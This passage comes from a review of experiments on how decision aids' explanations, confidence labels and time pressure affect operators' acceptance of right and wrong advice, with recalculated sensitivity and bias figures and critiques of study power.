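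Overall workload did not change significantly. Participants' trust in the aid's analysis of information rose from 4.76 to 5.22 out of 7, while the smaller rise in their trust in its decisions was not significant. With every display, they trusted its analysis more than its decisions. This trust was well calibrated, because Chan had designed the aid to analyse its own information correctly every time but reach the right decision only 70% of the time.

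### Did people become more discerning or more agreeable?

Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) can be worked out from the rates in the table. At level 1, people accepted 83.9% of right advice and 14.2% of wrong advice, so

d′ = z(0.839) − z(0.142) ≈ 0.99 + 1.07 = 2.06

c = −½(0.99 − 1.07) ≈ 0.04

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ from the group's rates | 2.06 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
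| d′ as Chan reports it | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| c from the group's rates | 0.04 | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| c as Chan reports it | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |

The two sets differ because Chan calculated a score for each person and then averaged them. The conversion to z is nonlinear, so averaging after it gives a different result from averaging before it. Chan also applied the usual correction to perfect scores. At level 3 there were only 9 wrongful overrulings, so at least 18 of the 27 people must have accepted all 14 pieces of correct advice. The correction turns 14 out of 14 into 14.5 out of 15, or 96.7%, which is lower than the group's actual average of 97.6%. It also caps d′ at 3.30, even for someone who made no mistakes. Chan's figures may therefore understate the improvement at level 3.

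By either method, the reasons and the predictions seem to have had different effects. Adding reasons made people significantly readier to accept advice, but the rise in d′ was not significant (p = 0.26). Adding predictions then raised d′ significantly without changing how ready people were to accept advice. People were more discerning with the level 3 display than with level 1, accepting more right advice but not much more wrong advice.

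### How bad would the aid have to be?

Rejection of wrong advice fell by 6.8 percentage points when Chan added reasons. This may well be chance, since it amounts to 11 decisions out of 162. If it is real, whether the reasons help overall depends on the aid's reliability, *r*. Reasons raised correct acceptance by 9.8 points, so they improve accuracy only if

9.8*r* > 6.8(1 − *r*)

which means that *r* must be above about 41%. An aid worse than that would do more damage with its reasons on display than without them. For the level 3 display the break-even point is about 8%, because its rejection rate was almost the same as at level 1.

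Nobody would knowingly field an aid that is right 41% of the time, but a better aid could become that inaccurate if an enemy learned to fool it. People would probably notice after a while and accept less of its advice, so the rates would not stay fixed as they do in the calculation.

The sum also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong identification and overruling a right one. With a 70%-reliable aid, showing its reasons would do net harm if the first mistake were more than about 3.4 times as bad as the second. That could easily be true when the wrong identification leads someone to fire.

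### The US Army's planning and monitoring experiments

Chan had expected a better result because of an experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory, which devised the SAT scheme. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants carried out missions by giving orders to several kinds of uninhabited vehicle. According to Chan, more transparency improved performance both when the aid was right and when it was wrong, without increasing workload or decision time. It also increased participants' trust in the aid's decisions but not in its analysis, the reverse of what Chan found.

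Chan calculated that 27 people would be enough to detect effects as large as those Mercado and colleagues had found. The study could have missed a smaller effect on how often people rejected wrong recommendations, especially since each display had only six of them.

The Army team drew a broad conclusion from its own tests. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016) wrote that team performance rose with transparency and that participants calibrated their trust better. One of the team's other experiments gives weaker support for this. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle as it travelled with a squad of soldiers. Three groups of 15 saw different displays:

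- the state of the vehicle's resources, such as its battery and communications
- the same, plus map zones that could help or endanger the vehicle, such as areas of possible shelling
- both of these, plus the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route, with uncertain zones drawn fainter

Participants answered questions about what was happening but had no advice to accept or reject. When asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, the group whose display didn't show the hazards scored 31%, and the other two groups scored 86% and 79%. This only confirms that people can read what is on the screen. On four questions that all three groups could answer, they averaged 78%, 78% and 76%, in the same order. Adding predictions and uncertainty to the hazard zones made no significant difference.

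Trust rose during the experiment in the group that saw hazard zones without predictions, from 57.2 to 60.7 out of 77, and fell slightly in the other two groups. The overall pattern was barely significant (p = 0.045), and none of the individual comparisons was significant. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Rerouting a convoy

The best evidence that reasons can help people reject wrong advice comes from the first of two experiments by the same laboratory. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether reasons would reduce *complacency*, the tendency to check automation too little because it usually works. Sixty people, mostly young adults recruited through the University of Central Florida, each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. As the convoy neared a possible hazard, software called RoboLeader suggested a different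 route. It made 18 suggestions over three missions, 6 of them wrong.

At the same time, participants watched camera feeds for threats, answered questions and followed a stream of text messages, many meant for other units. Some messages reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared, and a participant who kept track of them could choose the right route without RoboLeader. The simulation paused while participants chose a route.

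A third of the participants saw only the suggestion, a third also saw the reason for it, and the rest saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. Those who saw only the suggestion accepted an average of 3.25 of the 6 wrong suggestions. Those who also saw the reason accepted 1.14, a large and significant drop, but those who saw both the reason and the age of the information accepted 2.65.

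Seeing the aid's reasons helped participants reject wrong suggestions without making them significantly more likely to overrule right ones. Seventeen participants never accepted a wrong suggestion, and 15 of them had seen reasons. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen only the suggestions.

In both experiments the aid gave wrong advice because it lacked information available to the participant. Reasons helped here but not with Chan's ships, probably because the convoy supervisors had to remember that information from a message they might have read minutes earlier. Without reasons, they rejected only 46% of the wrong advice. Chan's participants had the missing information in front of them and already rejected 83% without reasons. If RoboLeader gives fog as its reason, the supervisor knows which message to recall, and if that message said the fog had lifted,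 the suggestion is obviously wrong. With reasons, the supervisors rejected 81%, about the same as Chan's participants did without them.

The age of the information was harder to use. A supervisor who learns that a report is six hours old can't tell from its age whether the hazard is still there. Wright and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity led people to defer to RoboLeader, but this is an inference, because they didn't ask participants whether they found the times confusing. The times might instead have made the software look thorough, since trust was highest in the group that saw them.

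### Was it complacency?

Operators can accept a wrong suggestion without being complacent. According to the instructions, the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so someone who had lost track of the messages had a good reason to accept whatever RoboLeader suggested. RoboLeader's explanations may have made the messages easier to use without making anyone more vigilant.

The researchers also looked at decision times, on the theory that complacent people decide quickly. People who saw reasons took 6.1 seconds on average to accept a wrong suggestion, compared with 8.0 for people who saw only the suggestion. By this measure, the group that saw reasons was the most complacent when it made mistakes, although it made the fewest. But only 11 people in that group accepted any wrong suggestions, so the average isn't very informative.

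Trust and usability ratings were also a poor guide to which display worked best. The best display gave reasons without times, but it received the lowest trust rating, 54.4 out of 84, compared with 58.6 for the suggestion alone and 61.6 for reasons and times. Participants also found RoboLeader significantly less usable with reasons than without.

### When supervisors could see both routes

In the second experiment, another 60 people could see possible hazards on the alternative route as well as on the current one. RoboLeader's reasons were longer and showed how it had weighed each hazard. This time the display made no significant difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

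The table shows the average number of mistakes in both experiments. The values of d′ and c are rough calculations from the group averages.

| Hazards visible | RoboLeader's display | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions overruled (of 12) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Suggestion | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Current route | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
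| Current route | With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Both routes | Suggestion | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Both routes | With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Both routes | With reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Among people who saw only the suggestion, those who could see both routes accepted far fewer wrong suggestions (1.00 instead of 3.25) but overruled over four times as many right ones. Their sensitivity was about the same, but they were much more willing to reject suggestions. They chose slightly fewer correct routes overall, 13.2 out of 18 instead of 14.1. The complacency measure would make this look like a great improvement because it counts only accepted wrong suggestions.

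In the first experiment, by contrast, showing reasons made people less ready to accept suggestions but also raised their sensitivity from about 1.4 to 2.2.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each, because the experiments used different people and the second changed both the map and the reasons. Wright (2016) concludes in a doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, that reasons "may be beneficial, but not dramatically so" when people have full information about their surroundings.

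### Reasons compared with confidence labels

An Australian group has since run a larger experiment that tested reasons and confidence together. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, each with a stated weight. Rain and other conditions along the route could change these values. An aid that was right 75% of the time recommended a vehicle, and students had up to 25 seconds to agree or choose the other one. After each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right. The same group varied the time pressure in another experiment.

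The plainer display showed the aid's recommendation and the weight it gave each factor. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of its calculations. Every student used both displays. About half also saw, on each mission, whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60% sure.

With the fuller display, students accepted significantly more of the right advice and had higher sensitivity. They also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload, and rated the aid as more trustworthy and usable. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice than with the plainer display, and they leaned further towards agreeing with the aid. These results are close to Chan's, but come from nearly five times as many people and many more wrong recommendations.

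The result is more surprising than Chan's because here the explanation contained the error. The graph lacked a rain symbol if the aid had left out rain on the route, or showed the wrong number if the aid had miscalculated. Students could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but a missing symbol is easy to overlook. A green border marked the vehicle that the aid rated better on each factor, and students may have read the borders without checking the sums, since that would save time and effort and would work whenever the aid was right.

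In 10% of the cases where the aid recommended the right vehicle, its graph contained an error too small to change the answer. The researchers included these cases so that students couldn't just reject the advice whenever they saw an error.

Earlier studies that Tatasciore and colleagues review had mixed results. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told people how reliable the aid was before each block of missions. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. This suggests that people check an aid's reasons when they already have cause to doubt it. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity.

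### Why the labels didn't help

A "somewhat confident" label did not make students better at telling right advice from wrong, or make the fuller display more useful. If doubt prompts people to study the graphs more closely, both should have improved. With the label, students accepted less advice, whether right or wrong, took longer and reported more workload. Overall, students who had labels did no better or worse than students who had none.

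The labels could give students only a little help, because even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time. Someone with no other information should therefore have accepted it, and the labels could only indicate how strongly to favour accepting.

Suppose a student has a d′ of 2 and both kinds of mistake count equally. For an aid that is right 75% of the time, the formula that Jamieson's group applied to soldiers gives a best bias of −0.55. A student who kept that bias throughout would be right on 87.3% of missions. A student who used the labels perfectly would shift the bias to −1.10 for "highly confident" advice and −0.20 for "somewhat confident" advice, and would be right 93.0% and 84.6% of the time, respectively. The two labels appeared equally often, so this student would be right on 88.8% of missions overall, only 1.5 percentage points more than with a constant bias.

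The experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. With 67 people who had labels and 64 who did not, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The labels could have helped more if they had led students to find errors in the graphs, but there was no sign that they did.

Confidence labels help more when low confidence means the aid is probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid that gave advice about ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Pilots who could see its current confidence followed less wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, which was a good policy on average but meant rejecting the low-confidence advice that was right.

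Tatasciore and colleagues also note that in some experiments where graded warnings helped, participants had a second task. Busy people may rely more on a label because they have less time to check the advice. The students had only one task and could work out the answer themselves if they doubted the aid.

### Army aviators with several tasks at once

A US Army experiment with busier participants found that transparency made things worse. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 qualified Army aviators do four tasks at once on a computer (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, November 2025). Automation could take over part of the work when a model estimated that the aviator was overloaded. In some sessions but not others, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. The researchers also varied whether aviators chose to hand over a task or the automation took it from them. Each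 aviator worked under all four combinations.

The display increased workload (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite. With the display, aviators managed their tasks less efficiently, monitored the system less well, and were less able to understand the situation and predict it. The display did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.098). Aviators relied on the automation more appropriately when they could choose whether to hand over a task.

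The aviators had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether the display would have helped them catch errors. But the experiment helps explain why transparency lowers workload in some studies and raises it in others. The bar graphs spared the students arithmetic, while the aviators' display described the automation and so gave them something else to watch.

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such a display by default and showing it only in certain phases of a flight or when the aviator asks. This would keep workload down, but it depends on people knowing when to ask. An operator who doesn't suspect the advice is wrong has little reason to open the explanation, and some people in the hotel experiment never opened theirs.

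## What does time pressure do to the use of explanations?

An operator who opens an explanation needs time to read it. Experimenters have created time pressure in several ways. A hard deadline ends the trial after a set number of seconds. A prompt to be quick, such as a countdown, still lets people take longer. A high rate of events or a second task puts no limit on any one decision, but time spent on one contact leaves less for the next contact or the other task. Results from one kind of pressure may not hold for another, because people can take extra time on a hard case under a countdown but not under a hard deadline.

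Time pressure could plausibly have opposite effects on the use of explanations. It might cancel their benefit, because people have no time to read them. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) describe how anchoring would make this worse, because moving away from the aid's answer takes effort and people under pressure stop adjusting sooner.

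Alternatively, pressure might increase the benefit of explanations, because a good one spares people work they would have no time to do themselves. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, most studies have found that transparency shortens decision time or leaves it unchanged. But people can also save time by checking less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants choosing uninhabited vehicles could check the aid's advice with a calculator, at a financial penalty. With a more transparent aid, they checked less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate.

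Both predictions could be right at different deadlines. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to check a recommendation without an explanation and 8 seconds with one. With 25 seconds available, they can check it either way, so the explanation saves time but prevents no errors. With 12 seconds, they can check it only with the explanation, so the explanation is most useful here. With 5 seconds, they can't check it even with the explanation. An experiment that compares only two deadlines could therefore find that pressure increases the benefit, reduces it or makes no difference.

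### Deadlines of 4 to 25 seconds

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), tested this directly. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds per mission to accept or reject an aid's choice of uninhabited vehicle, a task also used in the experiment on confidence labels. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy and raised trust and usability ratings, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

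The transparent display may still have helped at 12 seconds. Suppose the shorter deadline lowers accuracy from 80% to 74% with a plain display and from 84% to 78% with a transparent one. Accuracy falls by 6 points with either display, so transparency has not offset the time pressure, but people in a hurry are still 4 points more accurate with the transparent display. If the real results followed this pattern, they would count against both predictions. They would also fit poorly with Tatasciore and Loft's conclusion that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information.

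Transparency may have failed to offset time pressure because the two affected different decisions. People in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment caught fewer of the aid's errors at the shorter deadline, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the transparent display mostly helped them accept correct advice and made them more willing to agree with the aid. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments, including this one, and likewise found that, on average, transparency improved acceptance of correct advice but not rejection of wrong advice.

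Salatino and colleagues tested much shorter deadlines on military personnel, though without explanations. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played a drone operator deciding whether to attack. They had 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 in others, and worked both with and without an AI's recommendation. The researchers expected people to rely more on the AI when hurried, but they reported that only the type of scenario significantly affected the decision to attack. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones.

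Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI's advice, with an average rating of 69 with it and 75 without it on a scale from −100 to 100. The shorter deadline also lowered the rating, from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pressure leads to overreliance, but a person can feel less responsible without following the advice more often. Someone with 4 seconds to choose may feel less responsible because they had little chance to think.

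### A countdown that people could ignore

Swaroop and colleagues used a milder form of time pressure. People recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI's advice came with a short explanation naming an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Prescribing a correct but inferior medicine earned half marks.

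In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half had a timer that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers. Some people saw the advice before answering, while others had to answer first and could change their answers after seeing it. In the table, "bad advice" includes advice to use inferior medicines as well as wrong ones.

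| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score, advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Score, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, own answer first | 79 | 55 |
| Bad advice followed, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Bad advice followed, own answer first | 36% | 44% |

People who saw the advice first followed significantly more bad advice when timed (p = 0.008), but their scores fell by only 3 points. The AI gave bad advice on 40% of puzzles, so the increase affected about 7% of all puzzles, and some of the medicines chosen on those puzzles earned half marks.

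The scores also suggest that the AI helped more under time pressure. People who saw its advice first beat those without AI by 11 points when there was no timer and by 23 points when there was one. But only about 40 people worked without AI, and the 12-point increase has a standard error of about 7, so it could be due to chance. The experiment also can't show that the explanation contributed anything, because nobody saw the advice without the explanation.

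Whether it is better to show advice first depends on how serious a mistake would be. At the average speeds with the timer, a person would score about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first, and about 17 if they had to answer first. But seeing the advice first would also lead them to follow about 7 pieces of bad advice instead of 4. That trade-off might be acceptable for someone clearing a backlog of routine images, but not for a crew who might shoot down a friendly aircraft.

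In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people. The timer had no significant effect on how much bad advice people followed when the advice came first (51% with­out the timer and 56% with it). Once people had worked with the timer, they kept up their faster pace after it was gone. Such carry-over may also have hidden an effect of the deadline on the Belgian officers, who worked under both deadlines.

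Time pressure can reduce or increase people's reliance on an AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less, possibly because hurried people keep their first answer. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading pathology images, found that time pressure increased the weight 28 participants gave to an AI's advice relative to their own estimates, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

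*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested the effect of telling people to slow down. When their trust in a vehicle-management aid seemed inappropriate, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

### Many events at once

A busy operator may be short of time even when no single decision has a deadline. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) had 17 people redirect surveillance assets at short notice, under low or high task demand. Participants worked by hand, with a decision aid that was right 80% of the time, or with a version of the aid that also displayed the factors affecting the reliability of its recommendation.

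People covered significantly more of what they had to watch with a correct aid than by hand. Their performance suffered when the aid was wrong, but less so if they could see the contextual information. This is one of the few results in which extra information helped specifically when the advice was wrong. It may have helped because it showed the conditions under which the aid fails, whereas a list of reasons usually supports the aid's answer.

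The experiment is too small to show convincingly that context helps more when demand is high. Even if all 17 people worked under every condition, comparing the benefit of context between the two levels of demand would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. In a larger line of work, Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency did not offset the harm done by either a second task or a shorter deadline.

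*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) used the fastest task. In an online game, 180 people defended cities from missiles, 30% of which were going to miss. Three missiles appeared every five seconds at the easy level and every four seconds at the hard level, where they also flew faster. An agent that was 80% reliable could aim for the player. The players were split into six groups of 30, each with a different display, and there were two displays for each SAT level. Every group played with the display alone, the agent alone and both together.

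Players did better whenever the agent was aiming, with or without a display. When they aimed for themselves, numbers showing which missiles to hit first raised *precision*, the share of destroyed missiles that were real threats, by 5 percentage points compared with an earlier session without help. Lines showing each missile's path did the same. But a display of the order in which the agent would attack its targets lowered the share of threats destroyed by 9 points. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

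Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 displays led to better performance, but the SAT level explains little here. The priority numbers were a level 1 display, but so were the coloured shapes that marked threats, and those shapes didn't help at all. The missile paths were level 2. The article also contradicts itself on whether people did better with displays that describe the situation or with ones that steer them towards a choice. On average, precision rose by 4 points with the three descriptive displays and did not rise with the other three.

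Practice may explain some of these gains, because everyone played the session without help first, but it can't explain the differences between groups. The experiment shows that people can use some displays at great speed. Because Daronnat and colleagues report results for the easy and hard levels together, it doesn't show whether the displays become more or less useful as the pace rises.

### Explanations that take longer to use

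A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have changed the software's answer. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested such explanations on cybersecurity alerts, which analysts have to sort quickly into real threats and false alarms. For example, the software would have given an alert lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. For some alerts, participants could also move sliders to see how the software's decision would change.

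Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of the explanations in the table. The last two columns are calculations of what someone would achieve in an hour of continuous work at the average speed and accuracy.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Right per hour | Wrong per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 127 | 68 |
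| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 153 | 63 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 132 | 37 |
| Confidence, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 155 | 34 |

People were more accurate with counterfactuals than with written reasons, but they were slower and reported more workload. In an hour, they would make 26 fewer mistakes but get 21 fewer alerts right, because they would get through fewer alerts. Counterfactuals are worth the extra time when a mistake would do serious harm and the queue is short. If alerts arrive faster than analysts can read them, some real threats will go unexamined. A confidence display with an optional reason did well on both accuracy and speed.

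These differences are less certain than they look. With only four alerts per explanation, each person's accuracy could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so luck would affect it a lot. The F statistic compares the differences between displays with random variation. Ordinary chance variation around the averages in the table would give an F of about 3, which is barely significant, but Rajhans reports 18.42. A figure that high would require participants to have performed almost identically to one another. The experiment also had no deadline and no condition with the software's answer alone, so it can't show whether counterfactuals would still help an analyst who had only ten seconds.

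Longer explanations can also take time without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to follow more predictions, many of them wrong, and did not meaningfully change overall accuracy. People decided most slowly with the most persuasive version.

### Which explanations can people use in seconds?

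The time people take with an explanation gives a rough idea of where it could be useful. The table compares these times for the forms of explanation tested in experiments. For the missile game it gives the arrival rate instead, because players didn't make separate timed decisions.

| Explanation | Time available or taken | Did the experiment vary the pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority numbers or predicted paths | A missile every 1.3 to 1.7 seconds | Yes, but the results are combined |
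| Threat gauge above a soldier | 3.3 seconds | No |
| Reference images of vehicles | Up to 8.7 seconds | No |
| Bar graphs of the aid's calculations | Limit of 12 or 25 seconds | Yes |
| Counterfactual for a security alert | 21 seconds | No |
| Written reasons for a ship's identity | 24 to 33 seconds | No |
| Intermediate step in a logic puzzle | 41 seconds with a timer, 76 without | Yes, but everyone with advice saw it |

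Symbols and numbers attached to the target are the best candidates for decisions that take a few seconds, though the soldiers' gauge was quick to read and still did not improve accuracy. Graphs and short written reasons need about 10 to 30 seconds. Explanations that require weighing conflicting evidence probably need minutes. The main example is the US Navy's list of evidence for and against a threat, which officers valued when they had time to read it.

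These times come mostly from people who had just learned the display, and practice can make an explanation faster to use. In the second of two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions with an 80%-reliable aid and had up to 30 seconds per mission. In the first block, people with the transparent display were no faster or more accurate than people with the plain one. In the last block, the transparent-display group made correct decisions faster (*d* = 0.66) and was better at telling right advice from wrong (*d* = 0.60). So a trained operator might get more from an explanation in 12 seconds than a student does.

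Letting operators open the explanation when they need it, as the US Army researchers recommended for aviators, has had disappointing results. Across both experiments, students who could choose the transparent display did so on only 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never did. In the first experiment, where students rated each mission's difficulty, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be hard. But having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

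Another option is to explain the aid before the pressure begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied simulated collision avoidance at sea. People who learned from the instructions which information the aid used followed its advice more and performed better, while an explanation during the task did not have these benefits. A briefing takes no time at the moment of decision. However, it can't show that the aid is wrong about a particular ship, and it may lead people to follow a poor aid too readily, as happened with Dzindolet's students.

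None of the experiments on identifying vehicles, ships, aircraft or soldiers compared an explanation with the aid's answer alone at more than one deadline. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, which would be long enough to read a written explanation for one aircraft but perhaps not for three. An experiment that compared explanations with the answer alone at deadlines of 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds could show how much time operators need before an explanation helps them catch a mistake.

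## Is it the explanation that helps, or the extra information?

A more detailed display often adds facts about the target as well as reasons for the advice. If operators then do better, the facts alone may have caused the improvement. This problem arose with Helldin's graphs of sensor values for fighter pilots.

Three displays would separate the two effects. This example is invented.

| Display | What an air-defence operator sees |
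|---|---|
| Answer | "Hostile" |
| Answer and facts | "Hostile", with the aircraft's speed, height and course listed beside it |
| Answer, facts and link | The same, with speed and height marked as the reasons for "hostile" |

An experiment can measure how much the extra facts help by adding them to the bare answer. It can then measure how much the explanation helps by marking some of those facts as reasons and changing nothing else on the screen. An experiment that compares only the bare answer with the full display measures the two effects together.

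Few experiments have made the comparison needed to tell whether the explanation or the extra information helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, all of which compared displays showing less with displays showing more.

The problem is clearest when the sparse display leaves out essential information. In a study of helicopter landing zones by the Dutch aerospace laboratory, eight participants used displays with four levels of detail. They did poorly with the sparsest one, but it lacked information they needed to reach the right answer, so the result can't be attributed to a missing explanation. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with eight people even the ranking of the displays is uncertain.

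### Extra facts without a recommendation

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), an Australian experiment, comes closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of recommendations. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission. Different groups saw no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and everyone worked both with and without recommendations. The information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

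More information made decisions faster, lowered workload, and raised ratings of trust and usability. But it improved accuracy significantly only when people also had a recommendation. This suggests that people used the information more to judge the recommendation than to choose a vehicle themselves. The evidence is indirect, because one gain can be significant and the other not, even when they are nearly the same size. The experiment also varied the information and the recommendations, but not the explanation of how they were connected.

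People chose faster and more accurately with recommendations, but they became worse at telling whether the system's information was right. The researchers suggest that people studied the information more closely when they decided without advice. An aid could therefore improve most decisions and still make people more likely to miss a faulty sensor reading.

Explanations may add little when people can look up the facts themselves. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered information step by step before picking out a ship. A decision aid cut the average number of steps from 20.0 to 15.9 and raised accuracy. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change the number of steps (16.5 with transparency and 15.1 without) or the accuracy. Based on the reported tests, the study appears to have had 126 participants, enough to detect a difference of about half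 a standard deviation.

### The same facts, with and without reasons

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) kept the facts about each case the same whether or not participants saw an explanation. The team, which included US Army Research Laboratory researchers, recruited 300 people online, and each read 50 short descriptions of real people. Half judged whether the person's income was high or low, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years. Some participants saw only the description, some also saw an AI's prediction, and some saw both with an explanation of the prediction.

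The explanation was a rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. As a hypothetical example, the AI might predict a high income because someone is married and has a degree. The rule showed participants which facts had determined the prediction but added no information about the person, because both facts were already in the description.

In the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction were significantly more accurate than people who didn't. Adding the explanation made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation improved accuracy significantly. People without the AI were right 63.7% of the time and the AI was right only about 69% of the time, so they had little to gain from it.

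Explanations also had no significant effect on how long people took, how confident they were, or how often they followed the AI. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations didn't widen that gap. Explanations may have changed how people thought they were making their decisions. When asked about their strategy, 34 of the 100 people who saw explanations mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only its predictions.

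A rule like this is equally persuasive when the AI is wrong. If the married graduate has a low income, the participant still reads that marriage and a degree predict a high one. To reject the prediction, they would need to know something the AI didn't or weigh the same facts better.

Alufaisan and colleagues argue that low statistical power does not explain the null result, but they planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects. Comparing all 100 people who saw explanations with the 100 who saw predictions alone would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, roughly 4 percentage points, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

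People who saw AI predictions of income with explanations did far better than people with no AI (p < 0.001), so explanations would have seemed to work if the experiment had not included a group that saw only predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) cites studies of medical diagnosis, data annotation and lie detection in which people given an AI with explanations also outperformed people working alone.

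The few earlier experiments that compared explanations with predictions alone had mixed results, according to Alufaisan and colleagues. Explanations helped people judge the fat content of food from pictures and tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. They did not help in a study of reoffending and loans, and people did worse with them in studies of property values and incomes.

These results may differ because people were shown different kinds of material. A picture or a page of text contains details that people overlook, and an explanation can draw attention to them. A short list of facts about a person leaves much less to overlook. If that is the reason, people shown the same facts may not take in the same facts, and an explanation could help with sensor imagery even though it did not help with lists.

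### Adding the AI's uncertainty

Several of the same researchers then tested a display of an AI's uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people judge incomes, credit risks or students' grades. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some saw the prediction with a graphic of its uncertainty. The graphic gave no reasons for the prediction, but unlike the rules in the earlier experiment, it added information that was not in the description.

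People who saw the uncertainty were slightly more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.049). Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and they took no longer. The reported tests imply a gain of about 0.27 standard deviations from adding the uncertainty, compared with about 1.15 from adding the prediction.

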